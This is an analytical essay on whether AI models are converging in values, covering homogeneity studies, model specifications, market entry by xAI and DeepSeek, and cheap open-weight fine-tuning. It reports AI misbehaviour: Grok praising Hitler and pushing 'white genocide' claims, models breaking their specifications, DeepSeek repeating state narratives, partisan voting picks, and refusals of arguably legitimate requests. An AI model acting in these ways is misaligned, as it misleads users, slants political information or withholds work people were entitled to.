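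Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no reliable trend across the major developers after separating small models from large ones. One-word answers are weak evidence about values, but the category closest to values asked models to name a virtue. Answers varied more in that category than in any other, and the most common, honesty, made up only 23 percent of them.

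### Similar content in different forms

Whether models are growing more alike depends on which feature is measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of answers from three years of models and found a significant fall in variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results using 25 measures of features such as meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and how answers open and close.

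For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question from one model (D_same), between two answers to the same question from different models (D_different), and between two answers picked at random from all questions and models (D_random). They combined these into a similarity score:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from a single model do, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do. The scores below come from 18 models. The last column compares models from five open-weight families released in 2024 with their successors from 2026.

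| Feature | Similarity score, N | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.91 | −10% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +10% |
| Use of lists | 0.70 | −40% |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.34 | +1% |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 | +85% |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 | +169% |

On the embedding measure, models are converging in overall meaning, as Patel and colleagues also report. But of the 21 measures on which the distance between models changed significantly, 14 showed an increase. Over the same period, each model's own answers became more alike on most measures. Human judgments also suggest that embeddings are a coarse measure. Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and their ratings matched the sentence-by-sentence measure better than the embedding measure.

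The growing differences are less encouraging for value discovery than they look. A distinctive greeting may be part of a warm or reserved manner, but it does not show whether the model will point out a flaw in a business plan. Qiu and colleagues also tested mostly small models, to limit the cost of repeated sampling, so the largest models may follow a different pattern.

### Where the likeness begins

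Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on an enormous collection of writing produces a base model, which can continue a given text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and good answers, and later stages reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. If models became alike only in the later stages, a developer could restore variety fairly cheaply by changing those stages.

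Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced models' preference for certain comparisons back to the base model. They fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they would test. The model still favoured one comparison for most of those topics, such as a river for time. They then added one new metaphor per topic. If it used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose sharply, to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. If it compared time to a sandwich, or another topic to some other food, the model did not adopt it and usually kept its old favourite.

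The researchers then had three base models, without fine-tuning, continue a text that began like a helpful assistant's reply. Each model already had a strong preference for one metaphor for time, though not always the same one. Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, while OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent, respectively.

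Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies similarity but does not introduce it. That is slightly too strong, because the model in their tests learned an implausible comparison after five to seven repetitions, and commercial developers fine-tune on far more data than these tests used. A developer could presumably produce an unusual trait by deliberately training for it, but ordinary training would mostly bring out traits the model already had.

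Parikh's evidence from three open series of models fits this account. In the largest, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common choice among the 105 models from 23 to 54 percent, and later training barely changed it. Yet the base models already gave that choice the highest probability among the leading candidates in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. Qiu and colleagues found that the later stages had a larger effect, bringing the outputs of two Allen Institute models with different base models considerably closer in meaning. They also found that fine-tuning introduced many of the differences in layout and phrasing.

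### Conflicts between values

Models could use similar metaphors and still differ over how to treat users. One study close to this question, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), looked at what the law calls reasonable. It asked 26 models from six developers for numbers, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone or how many weeks the police may track a suspect without a warrant. About half of 500 people answered the same questions, and the rest gave the numbers they considered ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less than people's and tended to favour governments and companies more. These findings are early, but if all the developers' models share a leaning, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it.

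The largest test of values, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), found much more disagreement. The researchers randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. A model can do as the manager asks or protect the business from a bad decision.

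The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed each model's answer on this scale. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and on over 70,000 the disagreement extended across most of the models.

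Some of the differences were between developers. In the cases where the models disagreed most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. When a grieving user asked for a letter in a dead father's voice, three Claude models declined to write as the father and offered other comfort, unlike most of the other models. Other values, such as business effectiveness, showed no clear difference by developer, although individual models differed a great deal.

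These figures show that developers' models can differ over values, but they do not measure how often they do in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the requests to force a conflict and made many of them harder by giving the user a strong opinion. A single Claude model did the scoring, so its interpretation of the values may have affected the results. No group of people answered the same requests, so it is unclear whether twelve models disagree more or less than twelve people would.

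Models from the same developer also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had about 44,000 requests on which all twelve models disagreed widely. Similar sets for single developers held about 26,000 requests for OpenAI's five models and 21,000 for Anthropic's five. Much of this variety was probably unplanned. OpenAI's models disagreed most where its specification contradicted itself or left a question open, and where they disagreed widely, all five broke the specification nearly five times as often as on a random sample of requests. A firm can learn from unplanned differences only if it notices them.

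The Economist also found that knowing a model's developer is a poor guide to the model's values. It gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers use to compare beliefs across countries. According to *AI Worldviews*, an investor's summary of the results, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave almost the same answers, while R1's answers were far from those of DeepSeek's own V4 Flash. Counting developers can therefore overstate or understate how many different sets of values are being tried.

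The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built its *AI Values Dashboard* by making models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries thousands of times and ranking each model's preferences. It reports "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". Parikh cites the same dashboard as evidence that different models' rankings are almost identical. Both can be right if models clearly prefer some options to others but mostly prefer the same ones.

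*brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a follow-up to the stress test, treats each request as a contest between two values and uses the results to rank all the values for each model. The correlation between the rankings for two developers' models would show how alike the models' choices are. This might help researchers estimate ρ, but they would still need to know which choices served users better.

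### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The two best-known specifications read quite differently. OpenAI's Model Spec is a collection of principles and rules, each with a stated level of authority. It covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty, personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI keeps a public record of changes to it. Anthropic's constitution is more like a long letter to Claude about its character. It relies mainly on Claude's judgment, with a few firm prohibitions, and gives reasons even for those. It also discusses at length how Claude should respond to attempts to seize illegitimate power.

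The two documents also have much in common. Both demand an unusual degree of honesty and rule out even white lies. They are also similar in scale. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's into 205 testable points and OpenAI's into 197.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, compared the documents and observed that the models' behaviour is more alike than the documents are. When he gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts for a lecture, their answers were more similar than different. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to mock a short, balding computer science professor, which followed from the Model Spec. Barak suggested that the documents differ partly because the companies chose to publish different things. He added that a joint evaluation of the two companies' models had found similar behaviour.

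One reader objected to using that evaluation as evidence that the models hardly differ. The reader argued that Anthropic's constitution gives guidance for rare situations that could end in disaster, such as a model developing values its developer did not intend, whereas OpenAI mostly leaves these to chance. Ordinary prompts would not reveal such a difference. Another reader said that a version of ChatGPT had preferred letting millions of people die to uttering a racial slur, and that Claude never failed in this way. Barak asked a newer version of ChatGPT the same question and got mostly the opposite answer. He was reluctant to attribute a difference on one prompt to the companies' philosophies.

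A third reader concluded more broadly that successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini will tend to become very similar. Barak thought this went too far but agreed that useful techniques become widely known and that firms under similar market pressures will pursue somewhat similar behaviour. Firms with different customers or governments may not.

Barak's test was small and informal, and it came from an employee of one of the two companies. The stress test was enormous but consisted of hard cases. The two results are compatible if models mostly agree on everyday requests and differ when values conflict. In that case, most users would rarely see the differences, and buyers would learn about them slowly. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report how closely their models follow their specifications, which would help outsiders tell intended differences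 from accidental ones.

Even a shared document would not guarantee identical behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues had three developers' models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, each pair agreed only about 70 percent of the time. In one case, the models disagreed about a refusal to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into teenage slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the request might go against the user's interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the user was entitled to have the family's own text rewritten.

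### Causes that more firms would not remove

Shared training data is the most plausible single cause. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco point to the large collections of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The web also contains more and more chatbot-written text, so developers unintentionally train on the output of each other's models. A new firm that used the same pages would end up with a model that had the same tendencies, and one that saved money by training on a leading model's answers would end up with an even more similar model. But the models don't simply repeat common words. Parikh found that "serendipity" was one of the rarer words among the models' answers to "Pick a word", and that copying the word frequencies of ordinary text would produce far less agreement.

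Shared data still leaves some room for differences between base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied the models that developers use to score answers during training. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about fellowship, even after identical training on the same human preferences. Because fine-tuned models inherit traits from their base, firms that pretrain their own models may add more variety than firms that fine-tune someone else's.

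Training methods are easier to change. DeepSeek's V3.2 gave much more unusual one-word answers than an earlier model descended from the same base, so the difference must come from later training. The difference was mostly in how widely V3.2 varied its answers, and less in its first choice. Jiang and colleagues also found that automatic graders agree less well with people's average ratings when people disagree among themselves, or when several answers are about equally good. A developer that trains on such grades may push its model towards one answer where users would have accepted several. More firms would not help if they all adopted the same published methods, but any existing firm could change its own methods.

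Public benchmarks draw developers towards the same goal. Singer and Garzino Demo describe how a high leaderboard rank brings a developer press coverage, investment, staff and customers. A newcomer needs all of these more than an established firm does, so it has more reason to chase a high score. Adding firms would leave this pressure in place and might increase it. The pressure probably affects capability more than values, except where a leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, which gives every developer the same reason to train its models to please.

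Models are alike partly because their developers pursue the same customers, and this is the cause that more firms could most easily weaken. Five developers that all pursue the same large group of users and businesses have similar reasons to make their models polite, cautious and brief. A sixth might do better by serving people the others neglect, if that group is worth enough to cover the cost of the trial.

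Staff who change firms also spread ideas, although nobody has measured the effect on values. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, who co-wrote the stress test, co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab. New firms would hire from the same small pool of experts, which tends to keep methods alike. But people also leave to start firms because they disagree with their employers, and those firms may try things the old ones would not.

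The search model gives a rough estimate of how much one such firm could add. If four developers' results correlate at 0.75 with each other and a fifth's are independent, the expected gain from the best of the five is about 0.84. With ten developers whose results all correlate at 0.75, the expected gain is only 0.77. By this measure, replacing one of five similar developers with an independent one raises the expected gain more than adding five more similar ones.

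## xAI and DeepSeek: whether new firms can still enter

A new independent firm can help the search for good model values only if it can enter the market. Two firms founded in 2023 did. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached the frontier by spending heavily on enormous data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory financed by a hedge fund, came close with far fewer chips. Economists have a theory of how such entry, or just the prospect of it, affects the firms already in a market.

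### Contestable markets

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out the theory of contestable markets around 1980. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without loss. Entry is free if a newcomer can use the same technology as the incumbents and customers think its product is as good, even if entering is expensive. A firm can leave without loss if it has no sunk costs, so it can sell or reuse everything it bought. Customers must also switch before the incumbents can change their prices.

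Suppose one airline flies a route at a cost of $200 a passenger, including a normal return on its capital, and charges $260. A rival with a spare aircraft can sell seats at $250 until the first airline cuts its fare, then move the aircraft elsewhere and keep the profit. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. A rival can profit this way at any fare above $200, so even a monopolist can charge no more than that. A wasteful airline also attracts entry, because a more efficient rival can undercut it.

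In the theory of contestable markets, the number of firms hardly matters for prices. Baumol adds that the firms in such a market need not be small, numerous or even independent in their decisions. A market could therefore be perfectly contestable and still lack the independence and variety needed to discover good model values.

Baumol offered the theory as a benchmark and accepted that real markets rarely if ever meet its conditions. Critics doubted that a market close to those conditions would behave almost as well. Suppose the rival airline has to spend an unrecoverable $2 million on advertising and airport gates, and the incumbent matches its fare after 10,000 passengers have switched. Entry is profitable only if the rival earns more than $200 from each of them, so the incumbent can safely charge nearly $400. If the incumbent reacts after only 100 passengers have switched, a sunk cost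 of $20,000 protects the same fare.

Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds argued in 1983 that small imperfections could have large effects of this kind. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, cite later studies in which small imperfections had small effects, and point out that a newcomer can protect itself by signing contracts with customers in advance. They also concede that even a perfectly contestable market may produce too few innovations, because rivals can copy them for free. This limit matters more for AI, since rivals can copy a chatbot's manner for free too.

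### The evidence from airlines

Airlines looked like the best case for the theory, since an airline can fly its aircraft on another route or sell them, but the evidence after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978 was mixed. At first, large airlines' ability to enter apparently kept fares near cost on medium and long routes that local airlines served. But the economist David Graham and two co-authors found that fares in late 1980 and early 1981 still depended on how concentrated a route was, which would not have happened if potential competition were enough.

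Goolsbee and Syverson's *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* separates the effect of threatened entry from the effect of entry itself. When Southwest Airlines already flew from both ends of a route but not yet between them, it was likely to start soon. Other airlines cut their fares on these routes by about 17 percent before Southwest entered, and by 29 percent in total after it had entered. They made no such cuts on nearby routes that Southwest did not threaten.

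Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the exercise with data from 1999 to 2022 and found smaller fare cuts, of 6 to 8 percent under threat and 16 to 18 percent after entry. The cuts under threat were not statistically significant by the more cautious of two methods. Airlines now seemed to respond to a threat mainly by adding seats. Lawford also cites a study of 2007 fares, which found that one more actual competitor lowered fares by 4.5 percent and one more potential competitor lowered them by 1 percent.

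The threat of entry lowers prices, but less than a real rival does. The best evidence for this comes from a threat that was specific and close, and a laboratory that might someday raise $20 billion is a much vaguer threat.

Airline deregulation also brought in many real rivals, but few lasted. In *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose count 47 new airlines by 1984, of which seven were still flying in 1990 and two when they wrote. The surviving older airlines had built up hubs, airports where one airline dominates, and frequent-flyer schemes that made customers reluctant to switch. In the mid-1980s, regulators allowed many mergers, partly because they believed potential competition could hold down prices as effectively as actual competition.

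Even the money spent on aircraft was harder to recover than it looked. Used aircraft have an active market. But when demand falls, airlines all want to sell at once and prices fall too, so an owner can usually leave, but often at a loss.

### Grok's promised and actual values

xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus, and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there after 122 days. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and ranked at or near the top of public comparisons. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Grok reached the frontier on a test of graduate-level science questions within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. By then those developers had shown that the approach worked, which must have helped.

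xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX reports its AI business and X together, so the accounts show only roughly what Grok costs. In 2025 the combined business invested $12.7 billion in equipment and buildings and lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. It invested another $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as in effect a subsidy for this spending. Few other newcomers could count on such a sponsor.

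Musk wanted Grok to differ from its rivals, which he considered politically biased and too cautious. Before the launch, he promised an AI that would seek the truth above all. xAI advertised Grok as witty, rebellious and willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other systems rejected. SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true, grounded in evidence, logic and data. This is a rather thin statement of values, because every developer claims to want accurate answers. Developers differ in what their models treat as evidence and in how the models respond when there isn't enough of it.

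Grok often departed from the promise. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July it praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and traced the posts to an update whose instructions included not worrying about offending people who are politically correct. The same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature.

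More recent studies of its politics have had mixed results. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared 1,614 politicians' biographies in Wikipedia with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as though a more conservative author had written it, but this was true of only about half of Democrats. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates differences more than it favours a party, moving the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right.

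Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found a more partisan pattern when it forced models to choose a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local opinion made only a limited difference. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. Much of Grok's leaning may come from its web sources. It cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers, and without web access it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

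xAI therefore did add variety, though not quite the kind it advertised. In the mathematics of competing misaligned models, two opposite slants can serve a user in the middle better than one slant can, but only if the user recognises both.

### How users and rivals responded to Grok

xAI's failures did not visibly drive users away. According to SpaceX, the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later, a period that included the scandal over undressed photographs. This is poor evidence that users approved, because Grok is built into X and many of them may have stayed for the social network. Paying customers are a better sign of preference, but the newsletter theinnovationattorney counts only 6.3 million of them in the whole AI business, and SpaceX does not report how many pay for Grok.

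Grok's posts about Hitler did not deter the US Department of Defense either. Six days later, it announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

It is hard to find a value that rivals copied from xAI. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 put more emphasis on intellectual freedom and on discussing controversial subjects, and Grok's openness to such subjects was part of its appeal. But Donald Trump had just returned to office, and American technology companies had other reasons to move in that direction. That July, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. xAI's own "truth-seeking" slogan may have influenced the order, but a purchasing rule can spread a value whether or not users prefer it.

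### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek entered differently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model, o1, on mathematics and programming. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

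Much of the alarm was about the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek's technical report gave for V3, the model from which it built R1. That figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, and training took 2.788 million chip-hours. With 2,048 chips, the job took less than two months. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

The report states that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. The figure excludes earlier research, test runs, salaries and data, and it counts the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. Buying 2,048 of them at roughly $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips over the years. Repeating the run with DeepSeek's methods would therefore cost roughly the smaller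 amount, but the spending that put DeepSeek in a position to develop those methods was closer to the SemiAnalysis estimate.

Incumbents responded quickly with lower prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 and let people without a subscription try it. OpenAI had announced the model in December, so only the price and free access could have been a response to DeepSeek. Incumbents in China had responded earlier and more clearly. When DeepSeek cut prices in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and other large companies followed within weeks, with Alibaba cutting prices by up to 97 percent.

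OpenAI and Baidu became more open after DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model. Sam Altman wrote soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, opened its own that June.

Chips remain DeepSeek's main difficulty. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. This makes DeepSeek less dependent on American suppliers for serving users. Serving doesn't require machines to be as tightly connected as training does. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that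 one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which SpaceX built for Grok.

### Chinese content rules

DeepSeek entered the market without a published model specification, but Chinese law already dictated some of the values its models had to follow. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, harms national unity or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

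For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a developer to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. The developer must also keep at least 500 harmless questions, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The second test penalises a model that avoids every sensitive subject, so developers have to train acceptable answers as well as refusals.

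DeepSeek's models follow these rules abroad too, although the rules cover only services offered to the public in China. The models avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeat the official position on them. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is not neutral, since it belongs to a rival government, but independent users had found similar behaviour from the first week.

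The rules require all Chinese developers to handle subjects such as Taiwan in the same way, chosen by the government. They leave developers mostly free to differ on how candid a model should be with a grieving user or a hopeful entrepreneur. DeepSeek made little use of that freedom in 2025. It sold R1 on ability, price and openness and, unlike xAI, never claimed that its model would treat users in a new way.

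### What a newcomer can recover

Contestability depends on how much of this spending a firm could recover if it left the market. Computing is the most recoverable part. A developer that rents it can stop when the contract ends, and one that owns it can rent it to someone else, as xAI's owner has done. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay xAI's owner $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

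At that rate, sixteen months of rent, before the cost of running the machines, would roughly equal what SpaceX's AI business invested between January 2025 and March 2026. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the agreement proves the computing capacity is valuable without Grok. The business's revenue, including rent from Anthropic and Google, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

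This brings the AI industry closer to the theory than its huge budgets suggest, because a sponsor that expects to recover most of its money can afford to risk backing a newcomer. But data centres are also like aircraft in being hard to lease out when demand falls. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could leave after 90 days, and every other owner would be looking for tenants too.

Most of the other spending is sunk. A firm can't recover the money it spent on a failed training run, and a model that has fallen behind is worth little within a year or so. Salaries can't be recovered either, and researchers can take much of what they have learned to a rival. Data licences may not be transferable. Spending on reputation is just as hard to recover, and a newcomer has to spend heavily on it before people will trust the firm with their work. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is sunk, and so is the cost of the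 unpublished experiments that came before it.

Easy exit also hinders value discovery. When an airline leaves a route, another can fly the same aircraft on it, so passengers lose little. If SpaceX stopped developing Grok because its chips earned more from Anthropic, the chips would stay in use, but users would have one fewer set of values to choose from.

### The debate over barriers to entry

Both firms entered at about the time Vipra and Korinek published *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), which explained why entry would be hard. The paper argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training is expensive but each additional answer costs little, so the largest developer has the lowest average cost. Newcomers also have to obtain data that the big technology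 companies own and hire experts away from the leaders, while the leaders publish less and less about their methods. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubted that secrecy would keep newcomers out for long but made a similar forecast. They expected the firms that controlled computing and data to confine newcomers to building applications on other firms' models. They thought the best hope for a more open market was a "rogue" technology giant (they had Meta in mind) that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. DeepSeek later did much of this without being a technology giant.

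Others argue that better methods keep lowering the cost of entry, and DeepSeek's success seemed to prove them right. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people improving open models cheaply. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

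But leaders can use better methods too, and they spend the savings on stronger models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in January 2025 and said DeepSeek V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend predicted. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the leaders' spending on computing triples every year, as OpenAI's was due to do in 2026. Matching a model that a leader trained a year ago would then cost about 12 percent of the leader's current budget, because the leader was spending a third as much at the time and better methods have since cut the cost to about a third of that. Matching a model from six months ago would cost about 34 percent.

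A newcomer can therefore save a lot of money by accepting a delay, but the cost of staying one year behind triples every year. In this calculation, efficiency gains lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability but not the cost of keeping up.

Events since 2023 partly support both sides. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main firms at the frontier. xAI joined them in less than two years, and several Chinese laboratories stayed within months of the frontier. That is more entry than a natural monopoly should allow. But Vipra and Korinek had written that computing costs were not yet high enough to deter entry for long, and that the serious barrier would come with larger models. Inflection AI, which they listed among the leading laboratories, stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. None of the ten developers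 that Epoch AI and others most often place at or near the frontier was founded after 2023.

### Whether a threat of entry disciplines values

Hit-and-run entry depends on customers being able to compare offers before buying, as travellers compare fares, so that a newcomer can win them by charging less. If an incumbent's model has a fault that users notice, such as refusing harmless requests, a newcomer can profit by correcting it, which gives the incumbent a reason to correct it first. But a newcomer can't profit by correcting a fault that users don't notice or that they enjoy, so the incumbent faces no threat. Baumol's condition that customers see the newcomer's product as equally good is also hard to meet when the newcomer's advantage is an honest answer that people would rather not hear.

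Competition from DeepSeek affected one small trait that users could see, openness about a model's reasoning, about as quickly as it had affected price. R1 displayed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI showed only summaries of its models' reasoning. Many people liked being able to follow the steps. On 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after R1 appeared, OpenAI began showing more detail for o3-mini.

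Political leanings are much harder to see. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer Convovo's question about whom to vote for, and the preferences appeared only when the researchers used the developer interface. Parikh later got similar recommendations from the consumer apps by rewording the request, according to the Ukrainian report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Parikh was more concerned about milder questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, where a leaning could influence the answer without anyone noticing. A new firm with a more balanced model would struggle to advertise that balance to people who had never seen a problem.

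Developers can make their choices easier to observe. After the episode over South Africa in May 2025, xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives Grok. Few users read such files, but when Grok started praising Hitler two months later, journalists looked up the latest changes and found a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

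## Open-weight models and their community versions

A newcomer willing to be some months behind the frontier can avoid nearly all of the spending that xAI and DeepSeek had to make. It can take an open-weight model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or another developer and train it a little further on new examples. A university department or a determined hobbyist can afford to do this, and the resulting fine-tune can have a manner that the original developer never intended. If such versions count as experiments, there could be thousands of trials of model values, even though only five to eleven developers are at or near the frontier.

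### Giving a model a different character

Suppose a group of business advisers wants a chatbot that immediately points out the flaw in a client's plan. They first choose a base model whose licence allows changes. A larger model is more capable but costs more to train and run. Alibaba's Qwen models are popular partly because they come in many sizes and mostly under a permissive licence.

The advisers then gather examples that pair a client's question with the answer they want the model to give. They may not need many, since Zhou and colleagues, in *LIMA* (2023), trained a fairly capable assistant from a base model with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

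In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the example answers more probable. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. One grid of parameters, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method replaces it with

W + BA

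where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together B and A have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original. The advisers can publish these alone, as a small file that others add to the same base.

Training the whole model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. If the advisers have 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and go through them three times, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do that in about half an hour. The table uses a rent of $2 an hour, the figure DeepSeek assumed in its accounts.

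| Step | Assumptions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 billion parameters | Free |
| Examples written by people | 10,000, at five minutes each and $25 an hour | $21,000 |
| Examples written by another model | 5 million tokens at $0.40 a million | $2 |
| One training run | Half an hour on one chip | $1 |
| Publishing | A page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | Free |
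| Running the model for users | One chip for a month | $1,500 |

The hourly wage is what Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid their annotators in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The token price is Mozilla's estimate for a model about as good as GPT-4, which Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Shrivastava also reports that India rents chips to developers at about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. A model with 70 billion parameters would take about nine times as much computing, which is still cheap.

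A real project costs more than the table suggests, because the advisers will make many attempts and need people to judge the results. The expensive part is deciding what a good answer looks like. The advisers can avoid this by having another model write the examples, but their chatbot will then pick up some of that model's behavior.

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its tone. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small open-weight models 11 different characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They trained the models on a written description of each character and on the models' own reflections about it. They then studied which traits a model expressed when it had a choice, instead of asking it to describe itself. The training clearly changed these choices, and the new characters held up better against users'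 attempts to break them than characters set only by instructions. The models lost little or no general ability.

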